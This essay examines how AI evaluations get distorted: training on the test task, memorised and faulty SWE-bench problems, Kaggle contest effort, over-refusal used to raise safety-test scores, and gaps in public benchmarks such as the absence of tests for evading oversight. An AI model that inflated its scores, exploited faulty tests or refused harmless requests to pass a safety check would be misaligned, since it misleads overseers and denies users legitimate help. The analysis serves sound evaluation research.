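Training a model on the actual test questions is widely regarded as cheating, but training it on the same kind of question is not, even though this can have a large effect. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematical problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to a model's basic training, or choosing training data by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

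A newer model might do better simply because its developer used more computation. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the share of correct answers, C is the computation used in training, and r is the score from guessing. A model scores no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and α is the rate at which its score rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same computation.

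They then gave every model the same additional practice and tested it again. The practice was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K. In a second comparison, they used only older models and gave some of them practice in advance, to see whether this would reproduce the advantage. The table shows both comparisons in percentage points.

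| Comparison | MMLU, at first | MMLU, after equal practice | GSM8K, at first | GSM8K, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Lead of older models with advance practice over older models without it | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Giving all the models equal practice removed nearly all of the newer models' lead, and practice in advance gave some older models a lead of about the same size over others. Equal practice also changed comparisons between developers, since some model families that had looked much better than others no longer did.

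The researchers also tested whether newer models had memorised answers. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which of several possible endings a model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead with this method, but they had a large lead when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorised answers to MMLU would not explain this lead. Newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions.

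This is good evidence of a broken regularity. Anyone who estimated the relation between computation and scores from older models would have predicted scores that were too low for newer ones, and might have concluded that developers had found a much better way to train models. The evidence for effort substitution is weaker. Newer models did about as well as older ones on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual form, so the practice did not visibly displace other abilities.

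Whether the scores were inflated depends on what people took them to mean. A newer model can solve more mathematical problems as delivered, much as Chicago's pupils could add fractions. The scores are inflated if people read the newer model's lead as a sign of a deeper advance, because a little extra training gives an older model the same skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training for the test as misconduct and think it may be unavoidable.

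Their adjustment could be even more useful for a trigger than for a ranking. Some older models scored no better than guessing at first and improved by more than ten percentage points after practice, so a low score may only show that a model is unfamiliar with the format. Before testing for a dangerous capability, a regulator could train a copy of each model on that type of task. A developer would then gain little by leaving such practice out of its own training. However, the regulator would need permission to train the model, and practice material for a dangerous task may also be dangerous.

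### Seen problems and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a program's code and a description of a fault, and must write a correction that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by removing unsuitable problems from an earlier benchmark, and developers then widely reported their results on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting its own results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

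OpenAI found two defects that push scores in opposite directions. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found a serious fault in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of these problems. Some tests required a detail that the description left out. In one case, a program that solved the problem failed unless one of its functions had a particular name.

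The other defect was that models had seen some of the problems before. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to test what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original correction or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this.

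The two defects together are worse than either alone. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the 500. A model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score 84 percent. An equally skilled model that remembered the required details of half the faulty problems would score 92 percent. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the benchmark rather than better programming. The best published result had reached 80.9 percent by the time of the audit. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen before, but did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

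The problems that models had already seen show that the measure was corrupted, but not necessarily that developers acted dishonestly. The projects are public and many companies train on public code, so models could have learned the answers without anyone intending it. The faulty tests are not evidence for Goodhart's or Campbell's law, because they were there from the beginning and would have misled users even if nobody had cared about the scores.

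OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation. AI systems under human supervision judged 200 of the problems broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the problems are broken.

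A score of 80.3 percent means about 587 solved problems. If 249 problems are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even with the lower count, it must have passed at least 56. Some of these passes probably came from tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes, a fault the engineers found in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Others may have come from good guesses about unstated requirements. This audit concerns faulty problems. The earlier audit had found fewer and milder signs that models had already seen the problems in SWE-bench Pro. The rapid rise in scores is therefore poor evidence of gaming and an unreliable measure of progress.

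These benchmarks matter for safety because OpenAI uses such evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its own capability thresholds. A test that wrongly rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. A developer that wants a high score has a reason to look for such errors, as OpenAI did when it examined problems that its model kept failing. If a high score triggered regulatory requirements, the developer would have a reason to recheck only the passes. A regulator could ask for an audit of both passes and failures, so that the choice of problems to recheck does not favour either result.

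### Effort in programming contests

None of these studies observed how people divided their work. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, tried to measure this on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They collected 1,355 programs that contestants had made public, from 28 contests between 2010 and 2021. They used an AI model to count the techniques in each program and classify them as mechanistic or creative. Mechanistic techniques are standard steps that any data scientist would try, such as taking the logarithm of a variable. Creative techniques depend on understanding the problem, such as extracting titles like "Doctor" from passengers' names to estimate their age and social status.

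The average program contained 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Within the same contest, contestants Kaggle classed as experts used about 0.4 more creative techniques than others and about the same number of mechanistic ones. Each additional creative technique was associated with accuracy 0.86 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.05 points for each additional mechanistic one.

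Qiu and colleagues argue that competition leads weaker contestants to spend too much effort on mechanistic work, which raises the score without giving the organiser a model that works well on future data. Their data can't confirm this because every contestant was competing, so there is no group that worked on the same problems without a ranking or prize. The study compares experts with other contestants rather than high stakes with low ones, so it provides a way to measure effort but no evidence that incentives shift it.

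The large gain from creative techniques suggests that these contests rewarded the right work. One reason may be that Kaggle decides the final ranking on data that contestants got no feedback on, so they gain less from trial and error. But better contestants may also use more creative techniques and do well for other reasons.

The measurements have other weaknesses. A more capable AI model's labels matched only 63 percent of the first model's "creative" labels, although Qiu and colleagues used the more capable model's labels where the two differed. Only about 3 percent of entries had public code. Kaggle also awards expert status according to how many people like a contestant's published code, so contestants may have become experts because they wrote creative programs.

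A regulator with access to a developer's internal code and records could count safety work in a similar way, for example by counting original investigations and standard test runs separately. But these counts would become more indicators to improve once the developer knew about them.

### Refusing too much

A safety test can also draw effort away from usefulness. If it rewards only refusals of dangerous requests, a developer can raise the score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Refusing harmless requests is known as over-refusal. In the multitask model, refusing dangerous requests is the measured task and answering harmless ones is the unmeasured task.

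The goals of refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones compete less when the model is better at telling the requests apart. Suppose it gives each request a danger rating and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless requests have an average rating of 0 and dangerous ones an average of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developer can quickly lower the threshold, or do the harder work of training the model to distinguish the requests better, which might raise the average rating of dangerous requests to 3.3.

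| Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused, original model | Harmless requests refused, model that distinguishes better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 1% |
| 90% | 24% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 63% | 17% |

Raising the original model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from 80 to 95 percent triples the share of harmless requests it refuses. Both models get the same mark on a test that counts only refusals of dangerous requests. China's rules also limit wrongful refusals to 5 percent, a limit the original model could not meet while refusing 95 percent of dangerous requests.

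A Chinese provider that writes its own test could choose only questions that are obviously dangerous or obviously harmless, which even the original model would easily tell apart. The model could still refuse many ambiguous questions from the public, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. The pass rates in the provider's report could therefore be accurate but a poor measure of over-refusal in use.

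To detect the effect, researchers would need to put the same dangerous and harmless questions to a provider's models from before and after a mandate. If the newer models refused more of both kinds, the provider had probably just made them more cautious. If they refused more of the dangerous questions only, they had learned to tell the two kinds apart. Competition limits the damage where customers can easily switch to a less cautious chatbot, but not where every provider faces the same test.

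### What public benchmarks leave out

If tests measure only part of a legal duty, a developer can work on that part and neglect the rest. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well six public benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists as possible sources of systemic risk. They used an AI model to assign 194,955 benchmark questions to items on the list, and human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's judgement.

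On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods, and another 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. No question covered a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. China's 2024 document also omits self-replication.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. MMLU alone supplied 59 percent of the questions, and it was not designed to test for loss of control. Prandi and colleagues left out programming benchmarks, although programming skill is obviously relevant to whether a model could do AI research. They also left out SecureBio, which their own survey lists among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The study shows that good results on six well-known benchmarks would be insufficient evidence of compliance. It does not show that developers fail to test for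 the missing dangers, since they may use tests that are not public benchmarks.

It also measures what the tests contain, not how anyone responds to them. All six benchmarks could have had the same gaps without any EU law. Under the multitask model, the gaps would matter more if regulators gave these scores legal weight, as the AI Act permits when the Commission decides whether to classify a model as a systemic risk.

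Prandi and colleagues cite research suggesting that general ability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks. If so, a developer could reach the pass mark by building a more capable model, which might also be more dangerous.

### Developers under mandates

The benchmark studies do not record how a developer's safety work changed after a law took effect. It is too early to measure this for many of the mandates, since the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027 and the EU could not impose fines until August 2026. China's rules have been in force longer, but a provider's own pass rates cannot show what the provider has neglected.

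In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Dropping a category removes any threshold that could oblige the developer to add safeguards there, so the decision shows how much control a company has over when its own safeguard requirements apply. It does not show that OpenAI was avoiding a legal duty, because the change came before California passed SB 53. OpenAI could also have decided in good faith that other policies suited persuasion better than capability thresholds. Evidence of avoidance would be stronger if several developers dropped categories after such thresholds became binding, especially ones where their models were about to reach a threshold.

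The multitask prediction also depends on whether different kinds of work compete for the same people. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. These engineers could evidently do either kind of work, but not both at once, so product work and this kind of protective work are substitutes, at least in the short run.

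This is one company's report about itself, and it concerns a choice between products and protection. The transfer increased protective work, and no testing mandate is known to have required it. A mandate that tests for only some dangers might instead make a developer choose between two kinds of safety work. Engineers who can move from products to security can't necessarily move from testing for biological weapons to studying deception by AI models. To learn whether a mandate displaces untested safety work, an outsider would need to know which teams the extra staff for the official tests came from and whether the company later filled their old positions.
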